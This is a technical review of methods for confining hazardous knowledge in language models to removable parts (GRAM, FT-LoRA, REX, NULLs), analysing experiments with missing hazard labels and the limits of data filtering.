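To test GRAM with missing labels, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters on about eight billion tokens of general text, plus 1% more from four specialist domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. They removed the labels from half the training text. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the specialist ones, so differences in the results should reflect subject knowledge rather than familiarity with their layout.

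For comparison, they trained a filtered model without the labeled specialist text, treating all unlabeled text as general. This is equivalent to using a filter with 50% recall. They also tested FT-LoRA, which trains a filtered model first and then adds the specialist knowledge in removable adapters.

With all the specialist modules deleted, GRAM had a forget compute ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both the filtered model and FT-LoRA without its adapters. These are averages over three training runs, with a margin of about 0.01. GRAM was slightly worse than the filtered model on general text, with a ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99.

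In the same setup, the forget ratio of a filter with complete labels would show how much of the 0.60 comes from missing labels, but the researchers plot that ratio without printing the number. On general text, the filter's ratio was 0.92, lower than all three half-labeled methods, perhaps because specialist text also teaches a model things that help elsewhere. The closest printed forget ratios come from single runs with complete labels and 200 million parameters, and are about 0.70 for GRAM and 0.61 for FT-LoRA. With complete labels, an FT-LoRA model without its adapters is a model trained on filtered data.

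These figures suggest that losing half the labels did little harm to GRAM. They don't show that GRAM works better with fewer labels, because larger models tend to have lower forget ratios. The researchers also had to change GRAM's design for the half-labeled test, shrinking each module from about 10% of the size of an ordinary MLP to 1.25%.

The filter that missed half the specialist text lowered the ratio from the unfiltered model's 1 to 0.85. If a perfect filter would have lowered it to about 0.60, this filter lost well over half of the benefit. This fits the other evidence that the first missed documents do the most damage.

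A ratio of 0.60 is still not low, partly because general text teaches much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper. SGTM's ratio of 0.01 on Wikipedia biology doesn't show that SGTM works better than GRAM, since the subjects differed and Shilov and colleagues calculated their ratio by comparing models of different sizes.

Absorption is the natural explanation for GRAM's advantage. GRAM's ordinary parameters could learn from all the unlabeled specialist text, as the filtered model could, and also from some of the labeled text, yet they retained less specialist knowledge than the filtered model. Roland and colleagues also credit absorption but haven't tested this explanation directly.

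The unlabeled general text may have worked against this process. Each module had only about 10 million tokens of labeled text from its own domain, some of which the researchers repeated, while roughly four billion tokens of unlabeled general text also updated every module. Large modules might have stored general knowledge that the model would lose when the developer deleted them. This could be why the researchers had to make the modules smaller, although they say only that good performance required it.

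### Why adapters inherit the filter's misses

FT-LoRA trains in two stages. The model first learns from general text. The researchers then freeze its parameters and train an adapter for each specialist domain, which consists of two small matrices attached to an existing layer. If W is the layer's frozen matrix and A and B are the adapter's matrices, the layer computes:

output = Wx + BAx

Deleting the adapter leaves Wx as it was at the end of the first stage. If the labels are complete, W was never trained on the specialist text, so the deletion removes everything the model learned from that text. In Roland and colleagues' main comparison, which used complete labels and models with 800 million parameters, FT-LoRA and GRAM performed about equally well.

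Unlabeled specialist text goes into the first stage along with the general text. That stage trains W on this text before any adapter exists to absorb it, and the second stage can't change W. Deleting the adapters restores the model that incomplete filtering produced, which is why FT-LoRA and filtering had the same forget ratio.

When the removable part is trained probably matters more than its shape. In an experiment with complete labels, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as low-rank adapters and FT-LoRA's adapters as small MLPs. The results depended mainly on the training procedure and hardly on the shape.

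### Removable experts and source masks

Training from scratch is expensive, and many developers already have a trained model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes REX, a method for moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts of such a model. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

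REX copies the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text activates most disproportionately, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text can update only the copies. General text can update only the original experts, and the copies are switched off while the model processes it. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light round of unlearning to suppress any remaining hazardous knowledge.

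On Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, deletion alone lowered the score on WMDP-Bio from 83.2% to 62.9%, and unlearning brought it down to 32.4%. The researchers then reattached the copies, trained the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, and deleted the copies again. The score rose only to 42.8%. The score of a model that had only undergone unlearning, with no removable experts, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

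But someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies to reattach. When Jin and colleagues gave the same training to the model without the copies, its score rose to 63.0%. That figure is a better guide to what would happen after release, even though the instructions excluded life-science data and the training wasn't an attack.

Jin and colleagues used complete collections of hazardous text and didn't test REX with labels missing. Absorption is unlikely in REX because its design has no unlabeled group. An unlabeled hazardous document in the general text would update the original experts while the copies were off, much as a missed document updates a filtered model.

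In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) train without hazard labels. Their method, NULLs, gives each source a random set of removable neurons, called sinks. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 neurons that were active for every article and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which 100 were active for any one article. Two articles therefore shared an average of only 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks per layer.

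Every article updates the shared neurons, and these updates tend to overwrite details that only one article contains. A sink is active for far fewer articles, so it keeps those details more easily. When the researchers switched off an article's sinks, the model mostly lost facts that appeared only in that article and kept facts that appeared in several.

This is useful if a publisher asks a developer to remove one article, but much less useful for removing hazardous knowledge. If 200 missed documents state the same dangerous fact, the shared neurons can learn it, and switching off one document's sinks won't remove it. NULLs would let a developer remove a missed document's unique contents after training, but the developer would first have to find the document. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test missing or incorrect source labels, and leave open how to handle a removal request that doesn't match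 any source defined before training.

### Misses that resemble nothing labeled

Like the Spanish experiment, the GRAM test withheld labels at random, which is the easiest case for absorption. A real classifier often misses documents because they are unlike the labeled examples it was trained on. The designated parameters learn from the same kind of examples, so they may not respond to those documents either.

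Even a few such documents could cancel most of the benefit of localization. Suppose the classifier misses 200 hazardous documents, and a share u of them are unlike anything labeled. Suppose also that the leakage rate is 1% for the familiar documents, which is within the range measured for Spanish, and 100% for the unfamiliar ones. The model then learns about as much as an ordinary model would from this many documents:

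effective missed documents = 200 × (0.01 × (1 − u) + u)

| Share of misses unlike anything labeled | Effective missed documents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 5% | 12 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 50% | 101 |

At 5%, the unfamiliar documents already account for most of the leakage. They may also cluster on one procedure, so a model could learn more from 10 or 20 of them than from the same number of documents scattered across many procedures. The assumption of 100% leakage is deliberately pessimistic, but no experiment has measured the true figure.

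An example from economics shows that simulating a labeler's errors at random can badly underestimate the damage they do. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labeled job postings as remote or not and tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs. A pay estimate that should have been 0.150 came out at 0.086. When the researchers chose the misses at random, keeping the same number within each group of postings, the estimate was 0.128. The random misses therefore caused about a third of the error that the real ones did, although a pay estimate has little in common with a language model's knowledge.

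The problem also limits how much localization adds beyond lowering the classifier threshold. The borderline documents that a lower threshold would catch tend to resemble the labeled examples, so absorption should work best on those documents. Neither method helps much with a document that the classifier scored close to zero.

A classifier has to use little enough compute to run on millions of documents, and a keyword list matches only particular terms. A large language model can use context to identify a document's subject, so there is reason to hope that its designated parameters may respond to a coded or informal description that a classifier would miss. SGTM also handled the real labeling errors in the Wikipedia experiments better than the filters did.

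Those errors were probably fairly easy to absorb, however. A passage about a parasite in a medical article went unlabeled because each article could have only one topic, but it still resembles passages in articles labeled biology. A missed document in another language might be much harder to absorb. Gaber and colleagues found that small models transfer very little factual knowledge between languages, so a module trained on English virology papers may not absorb much from a missed paper in Arabic.

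In a post about GRAM, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues leave label errors that "aren't random and independent from the data" to future research. To study them, researchers could adapt the half-labeled experiment by removing the labels from every paper on one family of viruses and keeping the labels on all other virology papers. They would need to measure the model's loss on that family separately, because an average over all of virology could hide a complete failure on it.

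### Other limits

The missing-label experiments used small models. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models with up to five billion parameters, but removed labels only at the 400-million-parameter size. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model was even smaller. Both groups measured prediction loss rather than the ability to do anything dangerous. Jin and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge directly in large models, but with complete labels.

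Some knowledge may be impossible to separate cleanly. SGTM's 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment is one sign of this. Jin and colleagues found another when they removed hazardous biology: ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although they make up only 15% of its questions. Roland and colleagues warn that if a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them, and filtering would face the same problem.

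Developers also train a model further before releasing it, to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation between GRAM's modules and the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to a user who puts the missing information in a prompt.

GRAM would also complicate training a large model. Developers usually add up the gradients from several small batches before changing the parameters, and with GRAM those batches may belong to different modules. In a test on a model with 200 million parameters, a simple method of combining the batches gave a compute ratio of 0.75 on the specialist knowledge the model was supposed to keep. A more careful method, which kept each module's gradients separate, raised the ratio to 1.11 and left the forget ratio almost unchanged.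 Roland and colleagues think the effort and complexity could deter developers. They write in their post that Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to its production models.
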